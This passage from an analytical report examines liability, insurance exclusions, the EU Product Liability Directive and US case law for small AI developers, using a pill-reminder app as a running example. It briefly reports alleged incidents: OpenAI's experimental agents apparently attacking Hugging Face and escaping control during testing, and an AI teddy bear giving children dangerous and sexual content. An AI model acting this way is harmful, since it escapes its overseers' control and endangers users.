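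The cause of an insurance shortage matters to a small firm because it affects how long the shortage lasts. If insurers are short of capital, the shortage ends when they recover, but a start-up may run out of money first. If the law is the cause, the shortage may last until courts or legislatures limit liability. As evidence that such limits can help, Geistfeld cites a finding by Viscusi and colleagues that state reforms between 1985 and 1988 reduced premiums.

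### Pooling risks

Congress responded to these problems with the Product Liability Risk Retention Act of 1981. The act overrode obstructing state laws so that manufacturers and sellers could buy product liability insurance as a group or insure one another through a shared insurer, called a risk retention group. In 1986 Congress extended the law to all types of liability insurance.

Product makers therefore already had this right when the crisis began, but the crisis still hit them. The 1986 law mainly helped others, such as day care centres and cities. GAO found that few buyers had turned to alternatives to ordinary insurance in 1985 and 1986, but it was too early then to judge the wider law. GAO did not measure how much either law helped small innovators.

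Suppose 20 small firms form a group to insure one another, and each has a 2% yearly chance of a $1m claim. Each pays in $20,000 a year, which matches its expected claims, so the group collects $400,000. The group has a 33% chance of at least one claim in the first year, and a single claim would cost more than it had collected. To be able to pay two claims, the members would have to put in another $1.6m, or $80,000 each, which few start-ups could spare.

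According to Cummins and Weiss, insurers owned by their policyholders do best where the members are similar and the loss data are good. Doctors fit this description, and their mutual insurers, together with changes in the law, helped revive the market for malpractice insurance after the 1970s. Firms with unfamiliar products don't fit it nearly as well.

### Firms that dropped their cover

Beatty and colleagues studied what listed companies did when the price of product liability insurance jumped. Using annual reports, they found 60 firms that had bought cover before 1985 but stopped between 1985 and 1989, and 55 that kept it.

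A firm one standard deviation larger than average was 12 to 16 percentage points less likely to keep its insurance. Firms with no debt also dropped insurance more often, presumably because they could borrow to pay a claim. So did firms with heavy debts, which fits the judgment-proof argument, since their lenders would bear much of a ruinous claim. Firms with past losses they could still set against tax, and those that relied heavily on short-term credit, tended to keep their insurance.

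A firm's size and debts predicted well whether it kept its cover. This is some evidence against adverse selection as the main reason firms lost cover, because size and debts should not have predicted the outcome so well if it had depended on insurers' inability to tell good risks from bad.

Firms that dropped their insurance seem to have changed their operations or finances to offset the added risk, as Beatty and colleagues conclude. Between 1984 and 1989, the typical daily movement in share price rose from 2.4% to 2.7% among uninsured firms and from 2.6% to 3.7% among insured ones. About 13% of the uninsured firms had no debt in 1989, compared with 4% of the insured ones.

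The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. Volatility rose in both groups, but less among the uninsured, and the study had no data on what each firm spent on safety. Financially stronger firms were also more likely to drop their cover, so their volatility may have risen less for reasons unrelated to dropping it.

Even if the conclusion is right, it is little comfort to a small firm. A listed company can pay off its debts or sell a risky division, but a start-up with one product can do neither. The smaller firms in the study therefore had good reason to keep buying insurance even at crisis prices. The sample did not include firms too small to be listed, which might have gone uninsured.

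### Cover for harm from AI

Until 2026, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. General liability policies covered injuries and property damage, and technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies covered customers' losses from faulty software, whether or not AI was involved. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) calls this unstated coverage "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses from hacking that insurers found themselves covering about 20 years earlier.

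In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI from ISO, a Verisk subsidiary, took effect. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. A second excludes only advertising claims, such as a claim that a firm copied somebody's slogan. A third removes cover for work a firm has already completed. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the forms define generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses.

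Even a small connection to AI can trigger the exclusion. A builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. For a firm whose whole product runs on a generative model, the exclusion could remove nearly all of its product liability cover. The wording will also cause disputes. For example, it isn't obvious whether a camera system that only marks parts as good or bad creates "responses".

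Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level filings of generative AI exclusions that insurers had made by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force. About 97% concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

The count covers insurers that may use the exclusions, so it doesn't show how many policies contain them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) notes that their use may not become clear until firms renew. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* says adoption varies by insurer and state. Some insurers have written their own versions. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes Berkley's, which the insurer calls "absolute".

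Most insurers had not taken a position on covering harm from AI by September 2026, according to RAND researchers who read the insurers' state filings (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*). A policy that doesn't mention AI may well pay for such harm, but the firm will only learn whether it does after making a claim.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Pooling risk works when claims are mostly independent, but one AI failure can cause many claims. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes an entire production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. If 1,000 insured firms build on the same model and it fails, they could all claim at once.

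Specialist policies may eventually fill the gap. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10m to monitor the AI agents a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring could help a new firm, because the insurer can watch how the product behaves instead of waiting years for a claims record. But $10m would pay only ten claims of $1m, so Harbor will need larger insurers to share the risk if it wants many customers.

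Rosanes reports that no admitted (state-licensed) insurer offered a product to replace the excluded cover, whereas separate cyber policies were already on sale when ISO wrote its cyber exclusions. Specialist insurers without a state license can legally sell some types of cover, so AI policies may still be available from them.

Nobody appears to have published what small AI firms pay for AI-specific insurance or how many buy it. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to insurers, says most companies have not bought it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She also says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, insurers cannot simply reuse the security checklists they developed for hacking.

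*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) makes a plausible forecast, but it is too early to test because the standard exclusions are less than a year old.

### When customers demand proof

A small firm may be willing to go uninsured where the law allows it, but its customers or suppliers may not accept this. Australian drone operators struggled to get work without insurance, even though the law did not require it, and suppliers of implant materials demanded proof that buyers could honour their indemnities. Business customers have the same worry about a start-up, because someone injured by its product may sue them too, and a bankrupt start-up can't pay its share. Beatty and colleagues similarly argue that larger firms' insurance assures suppliers and customers that one claim will not cripple the firm.

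Customers commonly require insurance in their contracts. They may set a minimum limit for each type of policy and ask to be named on the start-up's policy as an additional insured, which lets them claim on it directly. Risklytics' *Insurance for the Frontier*, the website of a broker for AI companies, offers guides to these clauses and to the insurance certificates that start-ups need for their first lease and first large contract. The guides suggest that such requests are routine, though the broker has an interest in making insurance seem necessary.

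If a customer requires $5m of cover and the cheapest policy costs $30,000 a year, a start-up with one $100,000 contract would spend 30% of the contract's value on insurance, compared with 3% if it had ten such contracts. The cost is highest relative to revenue when the firm is trying to win its first customer, and a large rival already has the policy.

In the earlier example of three firms, the uninsured small firm entered the market without paying for safety, while the insured one stayed out. A customer who requires insurance puts the first firm in the same position as the second. This can protect the public by keeping out firms that could never pay for the harm they cause. But if insurers exclude every product that uses generative AI from coverage, careful developers lose the contract along with careless ones.

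## What liability do small AI developers face at the end of 2026?

A customer that asks a start-up for proof of insurance is worried that the start-up's product could expose it to claims. When the product uses AI, four parties may be involved. Suppose a ten-person firm sells care homes an app that tells residents when to take their pills. The firm is a downstream AI developer, because its app runs on a language model rented from a model provider such as OpenAI. The care home is the business customer, and the resident is the user. The app tells a resident to take a second dose, and she ends up in hospital.

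She could sue the care home for careless supervision, the developer for a defective app and perhaps the provider for a defective model. The last two claims are much easier to bring if the law treats software as a product. European law will do so from 9 December 2026, while American courts have only begun to consider the question.

### Software becomes a product in Europe

The European Union's new directive treats anyone who develops software commercially as a manufacturer, whether customers install the program or use it over the internet. This includes providers of AI systems.

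The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the directive to cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original cut-off was 9 December, which would have excluded products launched that day. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether that directive covered software.

An app already on sale moves from the old rules to the new ones if an update substantially modifies it, because the law treats the modified app as a new product from that moment. Unless product safety rules set a different test, an update is substantial if it changes the product in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee and creates or increases a danger. Adding dosage advice to an app that only sounded an alarm would probably count as substantial.

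Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically certified psychological harm), damaged property and lost private data. Lost money, privacy breaches and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to firms that sell AI agents under their own brand, which are strictly liable if the agent injures someone but not if it only loses someone's money. JPMorgan's clients, for example, bear any losses its agent causes.

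This limit removes most of the liability risk for a start-up whose product drafts emails or sorts invoices for businesses. A consumer app can still cause small losses to many people, for example by deleting their family photos. The new rules let victims recover the first €500 of property damage, which the old rules excluded.

It is less clear whether wrong advice from a chatbot counts as a defect, because information is not a product under the directive. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a health column's dangerous advice about putting horseradish on the skin did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that its app also only gave bad information. The resident would reply that she bought software meant to give safe dosage reminders and that it malfunctioned. Her argument seems stronger, since the directive expressly covers AI systems, but the courts will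 have to decide.

### Which countries are ready

A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the 27 member states, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so as of August 2026. Twelve others had draft laws, seven were at an early stage, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no visible progress.

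Germany has since passed its law, which Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls the first comprehensive revision of German product liability rules since 1989. Austria's justice ministry closed a public consultation on 12 November, but the government had sent no bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

In a country that has not yet implemented the directive, a victim will probably have to sue a private firm under the old law, though judges should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. A small firm that sells across Europe gains little from the delay, because customers in Germany or Hungary can already use the new rules.

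Januschewsky is the kind of developer the law now reaches. The author has worked in communications since 1989, builds software with an AI coding tool, and planned to start testing a first app with outside users in mid-December. Januschewsky thinks the directive matters more than the EU's AI Act to small firms that write software, and advises them to act as if the new rules already applied everywhere.

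### Proving that an AI product was defective

The resident cannot see why the app told her to take a second dose. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to hand over the relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents, and the judge can require it to make them easy to understand. A ten-person firm might need to take an engineer off the product for weeks to do this, even if it wins.

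If the developer does not hand over the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. It presumes the same if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When a case is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, she only has to show that one is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works.

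The developer can rebut each of these presumptions but may need to pay an expert to do so. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for complex cases easier to use. Such wording may breach the directive, which generally forbids national rules that are stricter or looser than its own.

A notice that the app can make mistakes will not protect the developer, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer also cannot rely on the argument that language models are unpredictable, because a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

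The directive excuses a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time, so a small firm cannot rely on its own lack of knowledge. Developers have known for years that language models invent facts, so this defence is unlikely to cover an invented dose. Finland does not allow the defence.

The developer also remains liable for faults that appear after the sale, as long as it can still update the app. If the provider replaces the model behind the app and the new version gives worse dosage advice, the developer is presumably liable even if it changed nothing itself, because it agreed to include a component that the provider can update. An injured person has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. The right to compensation generally ends ten years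 after the product first reached the market, though a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### Where the provider shares the liability

A model that runs inside someone else's app is a component. If a defect in the model makes the app defective, the resident can claim the full amount from either the app's developer or the model's provider. The provider is not liable if it can show that the app's design or the developer's instructions were at fault. Often both will have an argument. The developer will say that the model invented a dose, and the provider will say that nobody should have let a language model choose doses without a check.

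If a provider is outside the European Union, the injured person can also sue whoever imported the product or component. A European start-up that resells an American firm's AI agent could therefore be liable without having written any of it. An ordinary distributor is liable only if it does not identify its supplier, or a responsible firm in the European Union, within a month of being asked.

One clause is meant to help small software firms. A manufacturer that has compensated a victim can normally try to recover the money from the supplier of the faulty part. If that supplier is a small software company, the manufacturer can agree by contract to give up this right. A company counts as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and annual sales or assets of no more than €10m, with linked companies counted together. Victims can still sue the small firm directly.

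The clause suits a start-up that sells a navigation program to a carmaker, if the carmaker is willing to sign. The care home app, by contrast, comes from a small firm that uses a very large firm's component. The small developer has nobody further along the chain to sign such a waiver, so it has to try to recover money from its own supplier.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that puts exempt software into its own product is still liable for the software's faults, so a developer that builds on a model released by volunteers would have no supplier to share the loss with. The exemption is less certain for models that companies release free of charge, because a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. Januschewsky doubts that a free tool on a company's own website would qualify.

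The directive also bars countries from capping a firm's liability, so bankruptcy is the main limit on a small developer's losses. Governments can choose to set up funds for victims of insolvent firms. The European Commission must report by December 2030 on the directive, including its costs and the availability of product liability insurance.

### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI liability directive. It would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, including some that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

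Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called for AI firms to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, also wants the law to cover the testing and development of AI. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough.

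The product liability directive doesn't cover testing before release, because it applies only once a firm has put a product on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest in liability to recent incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened during tests. A new law on testing would mainly affect the companies that train models, while a broader law on fault could reach small developers whose products cause losses the current directive excludes.

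### American courts and AI apps

In the United States, the best-known ruling on whether an AI app is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

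The distinction resembles the European one between software and information. Garcia could pursue a claim that the app failed to check users' ages, for example, but a claim that a character expressed a harmful idea would be harder to bring under product liability. For the pill app, a missing check on the maximum dose looks like a design defect, while the wording of a single reply might not.

Conway also let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker. Garcia had alleged that Google's technology went into the service and that Google helped build it. A company that only rents out a model and has no part in designing the app would have a better defence, and its position would be closer to DuPont's in the jaw implant lawsuits.

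The ruling has limited force. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other families have sued on similar grounds. One sued OpenAI in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide, and its claims included strict product liability.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI does not settle the question either. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack that OpenAI's experimental agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to use proper safeguards when testing models it knew were dangerous, and that the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

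California sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to the complaint's caption, which mentions no product liability claim. The state wants a court order and civil penalties. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the case on 16 November. The case concerns how a large company ran its own experiments, so a win for the state would do little to clarify what a small app developer owes an injured user.

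### State laws and federal bills

Some state laws already affect what a small developer can argue in court or how much it could owe. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not exempt small firms. A defendant can still argue that its product did not cause the injury or that the injury was unforeseeable.

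Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which are meant to meet people's social needs. It requires operators to have, among other things, a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A person injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. For a small operator, 500 claims at that minimum would total $500,000.

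Size matters much more in the laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53 covers only developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500m. It normally doesn't cover a firm that builds apps on another company's model. The law is enforced through civil penalties and gives injured users no new right to compensation.

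Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would take federal law in different directions:

- The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. It would also restrict the use of contracts to escape that liability.
- The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about their models.

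Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first. The AI LEAD Act would expose small developers to lawsuits under federal law and leave them subject to state law, because it would override state rules only where the two conflict and would let states adopt stronger protections. The RISE Act would do little for the pill app, because the app's user is a care home resident, not a professional.

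American law therefore leaves the developer in our example unsure whether it faces strict liability, negligence or both. The economic loss rule would not protect it, because the resident has been physically injured. Section 230 probably would not either, since the dosage advice came from the app itself.

### What the provider's contract does

Most small developers accept a provider's standard terms without negotiating. OpenAI's Business Terms, published in November 2023, are an example of how such a contract can divide a loss. OpenAI has revised its terms since then, so a developer should check the version it accepted.

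Those terms capped what either side could owe the other at the amount the developer had paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. The most important exception to the cap was for two indemnities. The developer promised to cover OpenAI's costs from other people's claims related to the developer's application. OpenAI promised to cover the developer's costs from claims that OpenAI's services infringed somebody's intellectual property. Separate service terms extended OpenAI's promise to the model's output, but the developer lost that protection if, for example, it had ignored OpenAI's filters or altered the output.

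The developer's promise was unlimited and covered almost anything that could go wrong with its app. OpenAI's promise was also unlimited, but it did not cover claims by injured users, so if the model gave dangerous advice, the developer could recover at most a year's fees from OpenAI.

The table applies these terms to the pill app in a country that has adopted the European directive, and assumes that a court would enforce the contract as written. The developer has €300,000 of assets and no insurance, and has paid the provider €60,000 in the past year.

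| What goes wrong | Who owes the victim | Where the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Bad app design injures a resident, causing €2m of harm | Developer | Developer loses €300,000 and fails; resident bears €1.7m |
| A defective model injures a resident, causing €2m of harm | Developer and provider | Resident can collect in full; developer loses €300,000 through the indemnity; provider bears €1.7m |
| The model stops working and a care home loses €200,000 | Whoever the care home's contract makes liable | Developer can recover €60,000 at most from the provider |
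| An author sues for €200,000 over text the model copied | Developer | Provider, if the developer met the conditions |

The developer loses everything in both injury cases. But if the model is at fault, the European rules let the resident collect from the model's provider as well. The provider cannot use its contract with the developer against her, because she never signed it and the directive bars contract terms that limit a firm's liability to an injured person. The ban does not protect the developer, because companies along the supply chain can still divide the loss between themselves, subject to national contract law.

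A court might refuse to make the developer pay for a defect that was entirely the provider's fault. Some countries are also stricter about one-sided standard terms, even between businesses. But the developer would have to argue this against a company that can afford far more lawyers, and the developer may already have spent its money on the resident's claim.

In the United States, the resident would be less sure of holding the provider liable. She would have to persuade a court that the model was itself a defective product, that the provider had been careless, or that the provider had taken part in designing the app. If she failed, the second row of the table would look like the first.

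The care home can also demand an indemnity, which would commit the developer to covering claims against its customer as well as those against its supplier. Insurance could pay for some of this, but a policy that excludes generative AI might not, and many policies do not cover liability that a firm takes on only by contract. Before signing, a small developer can try to exclude model faults from its indemnity to the care home and cap the amount it covers. The care home is more likely than a large provider to agree, since it may be one of the developer's first customers and the two can negotiate directly.

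## Which findings carry over to small AI developers?

None of the studies of implants, vaccines, aircraft or platforms covers a firm like the one that makes the pill app, so their findings apply to it only as far as its situation resembles that of the firms studied. The table lists the features that matter most for this comparison.

| Feature | Why it matters | Small AI developers |
|---|---|---|
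| Whom victims sue | Lawsuits against a supplier can hurt firms that nobody has sued | Developer, its customer and, more easily in Europe than in America, the model provider |
| Harm relative to assets | A firm that cannot pay has less reason to take care | One injury can cost several times what a start-up owns |
| Predictability of harm | Insurers and suppliers avoid risks they cannot price | Low, because models make unexpected mistakes and many apps share one model |
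| Approval rules | Approval can cost more than liability, and can block lawsuits | Mostly none, except in fields such as medical devices |
| Time in use | Old products go on producing claims | Often only months, with frequent updates |
| Contracts | A contract can move a loss to a firm that cannot pay it | Standard terms tend to favour the provider |
| Kind of harm | Injury, lost money and speech fall under different rules | Any of the three, depending on the product |

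The last row rules out many firms. A start-up whose tool sorts invoices mostly risks costing its customers money, a loss that European product liability does not cover and for which American software licences usually disclaim liability. The findings matter chiefly to firms whose products can injure someone, such as dosage apps, talking toys or companion chatbots. Even then, it may be hard to tell who caused the injury. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people often can't trace harm from AI to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over everyone from the model's developer to its user.

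| Finding from older industries | Does it carry over? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers withdrew after lawsuits | Conditional | Whether providers can tell safe apps from dangerous ones |
| Firms launched less during lawsuits | Conditional | Whether the firm can afford to leave its product unchanged |
| Small firms improved safety less | Likely | How far the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets |
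| Firms with little to lose entered | Likely for consumer apps | Whether customers demand insurance |
| Vaccine makers left the market | Unlikely | Small developers have low fixed costs |
| An age limit on claims helped aircraft makers | Unlikely | Apps don't stay in use for decades |
| Immunity attracted money to platforms | Unlikely where people are injured | Whether the claim concerns the firm's own product |

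### Would model providers withdraw as DuPont did?

Like DuPont, a model provider sells a general-purpose input to many small firms. It often cannot foresee how they will use it, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025). The buyers tend to be smaller and less technically capable than the provider, but they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes.

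American law protects both in much the same way. Under the component parts doctrine, a supplier is liable only if its component is defective, if building it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work. DuPont had this protection but still left the implant market because winning lawsuits was so expensive. Paul Citron, then an executive at the device maker Medtronic, said that some established chip makers also refused to supply chips for implants, according to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, an article by Galasso and Luo.

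Fortune (2026) reported that families suing the small AI firm Character.AI over harm to users also sued Google, a richer company. Google had rehired the start-up's founders and licensed some of its technology in a $2.7bn deal. The families argued that the founders had built the underlying technology while working at Google.

But a provider can see how its customers use the product, which DuPont could not. In November 2025, researchers at the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer group, reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had told them how to light matches and talked about sexual fetishes. OpenAI, whose model ran the bear, cut off the toy's maker, FoloToy, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. OpenAI kept supplying other toymakers, and was then starting a partnership with Mattel, one of the largest. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually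 explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes OpenAI as saying that it monitors every developer using its models for harm to minors.

In this case, however, outsiders found the problem. PIRG later tried signing up as a developer with several providers. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and that only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether children would use it. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

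Suppose the pill app pays its provider €60,000 a year, half of it profit, and a faulty answer from the model would cause €2m of harm. The developer can pay €300,000, so under the European rules the provider would bear the other €1.7m. On average, the provider loses money on this customer if the chance of such an accident is above about 1.8% a year. Now suppose the provider has 100 customers of this size making health apps. Ten are careless and have a 20% yearly chance of an accident, while the rest have a 0.5% chance.

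| What the provider knows | Expected claims per app it serves | Profit before claims | Result per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual apps | €41,650 | €30,000 | Loses €11,650 |
| Which ten are careless, and cuts them off | €8,500 | €30,000 | Earns €21,500 |

Even a provider that can't tell which customers are careless could stay in the market by raising its fee by a fifth, which most health apps could presumably afford. Withdrawal becomes more attractive when the provider also doesn't know how many customers are careless. If half of them might be, the fee would have to more than triple. Polymer makers were in roughly this position after Vitek, except that they could not easily raise the price for implant makers alone.

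*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that bargains over fees with several competing app firms. Making the provider liable for accidents gives a similar outcome to making only the app firms pay, as one would expect if the fee can absorb the cost. Very strict safety rules could still make the provider leave the market. The model assumes identical firms and leaves out catastrophes and bankruptcy, which was what led Vitek's patients to sue DuPont.

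Competition among providers is another reason to expect less damage than in implants. FoloToy's bear soon ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to AFP. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the risk further because no supplier can take back a copy. A developer that switches to one keeps its product but may lose the only solvent firm that could have shared the cost of a claim. Switching is also slower in fields such as medical devices, where the regulator may need to review the product again.

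Model providers also compete with their customers, which DuPont did not do in jaw implants. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool that its rival SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service (Reuters, *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor*, 2026). The decision was not about liability, but it shows how quickly a developer can lose access to its model. A provider worried about medical claims could stop selling to medical start-ups and launch its own medical app, whose design it would control. Patients would still get a product, but the small firms would be out of the market.

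A provider can also hold back a model without leaving the market. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies models that attackers could misuse. Depending on the circumstances, the best combination of liability and timing leads to withholding the model, releasing it to some users first, or releasing it to everyone at once. If small developers are not among the early users, liability could delay their access to the best model by months, even if no supplier leaves.

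Withdrawal on the scale of the 1990s would probably happen only if courts made it easy for injured users to hold the provider liable, app makers could not pay damages or get insurance, the provider could not cheaply judge whether apps were safe, and the market was too small to be worth the trouble. Children's toys and medical advice come closest to meeting all four conditions. Coding and office tools are too lucrative for providers to abandon, and they rarely injure anyone. No provider appears to have left a whole category because of lawsuits. The earliest signs of withdrawal would be providers demanding proof of insurance from app makers, or setting separate, more expensive terms for health apps.

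DuPont could also pay any claim that a jaw patient was likely to win. Whether AI companies could do the same depends on the size of the claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) judged that many leading AI start-ups could plausibly go bankrupt over a sudden $20bn liability, though the largest listed companies would not. Those finances change fast, but a claim for an injury from a pill app would be thousands of times smaller, so the provider is still the party with enough money to pay ordinary claims.

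### Launches and the choice of product

Economists were applying this research to AI well before ChatGPT. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model in which a technology earns a firm *b* before liability and has a probability *r* of injuring someone. Each injury costs the firm *H* on average. The firm's effort to replace an old technology with a new one is

effort = (*b* new − *b* old) + (*r* old − *r* new) × *H*

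Effort here also equals the chance that development succeeds. The figures below come from applying the formula to an invented case, in which the existing pill app sends fixed reminders, earns 0.3 and has an injury risk of 0.1.

| Possible new product | *b* | *r* | Effort if *H* = 0 | Effort if *H* = 0.5 | Effort if *H* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers any question about medicines | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
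| Chatbot with a fixed check on doses | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.25 |

Liability stops development of the riskier chatbot and speeds up development of the safer one. Small firms complicate this result because bankruptcy limits their *H*. If a large company faces an *H* of 1 and a start-up faces an *H* of 0.5, the start-up will keep developing the chatbot that the large company has dropped.

Galasso and Luo argue that plaintiffs may prefer to sue a rich company, but that a rich company can insure itself and offer its suppliers better indemnities. They also warn that insurance for AI might be slow to develop and that high premiums could keep small firms out of the market. The exclusions of 2026 make these outcomes more plausible. Firms also can't charge more for safety features they paid for if rivals can copy them. A large company might share such features anyway, to stop one bad product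 from scaring buyers away from the whole category.

In a theoretical paper in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua find that making AI firms pay damages that exceed the harm in ordinary accidents can leave society better off, even when it reduces research, because it discourages firms from giving their systems too much autonomy.

The slowdown that Galasso and Luo measured during device lawsuits carries over only in part. Large device makers could leave a product unchanged for seven years during litigation. An AI developer usually can't, because its provider replaces the model the app runs on and, in Europe, the developer stays liable for faults it could still fix. American states also differ on whether a jury may hear about a later redesign. A developer facing a lawsuit would more likely keep updating the app and hold back new features close to the disputed one. If the disputed feature is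 the app's only selling point, the effect on a one-product firm could be worse than any the device study found.

AI firms can also respond to liability by choosing what their products record, and so what evidence a court will later see. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, calls this algorithmic defensive design. Galasso and Luo suggest that firms may build in data recording because disputes settle faster when both sides know what happened. But a firm that expects to lose would prefer records that reveal less.

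### Safety and entry at firms with few assets

The finding most likely to carry over is that liability has a weaker effect on safety at small device firms. Bankruptcy limits what the pill app's maker can lose, just as it does for a small device firm.

Large firms may lead on safety even without legal pressure. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given over 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. Courts cleared the scanner makers, but patenting on radiation safety more than doubled relative to patenting on other radiation diagnostic technologies, according to the Brookings article. The biggest makers moved first because they had the most sales to protect.

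A small AI developer can, however, get part of its safety training from its provider, which trains the model to avoid toxic replies or unqualified advice. In Tsoy's model, each app firm wants a certain amount of safety training and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied. The provider's training examples count for less than the firm's own because they fit the firm's task less well. If a firm wants training equivalent to 100 of its own examples, and the provider's 2,500 examples are equivalent to 50, the firm adds 50. If the provider supplies 10,000, equivalent to 100, the firm adds none. More safety training by the provider never makes the final product less safe. But the provider may do too little, because it must share the gains with its customers when they bargain over the fee.

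A start-up's weak incentives therefore matter less for faults that general training can fix than for things only the developer can do, such as capping the dose that the app may recommend. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, conclude that holding an AI system's operator liable can be desirable only if it makes the operator monitor the system. A firm that would go bankrupt after one serious claim has little reason to monitor it.

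Entry by firms with little to lose is also likely to carry over, because a founder can sell a consumer app without insurance or anyone's permission. The exception is selling to hospitals, schools or care homes, which often ask for proof of insurance.

Ringleb and Wiggins thought large companies were handing dangerous work to small ones. In AI, large companies may instead shift the loss by contract. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, says that leading AI companies use contracts to push liability onto start-ups that have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. OpenAI's 2023 terms fit that description. Such contracts divide the loss between firms but do not bind the person harmed, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. A provider that European victims can still sue therefore escapes less liability than Allied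 Chemical did in the Kepone case.

Hamilton's caution against reading liability avoidance into a rise in small firms also applies to AI, because founding a company has become cheaper. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reviews two studies of what happened after generative AI arrived. Marchesi and Tang estimate that firm formation rose by more than 10% in industries where AI can help most with founding a firm. Bena, Bian and Giannetti find that industries more exposed to AI had about 20% more start-ups, and that these were smaller.

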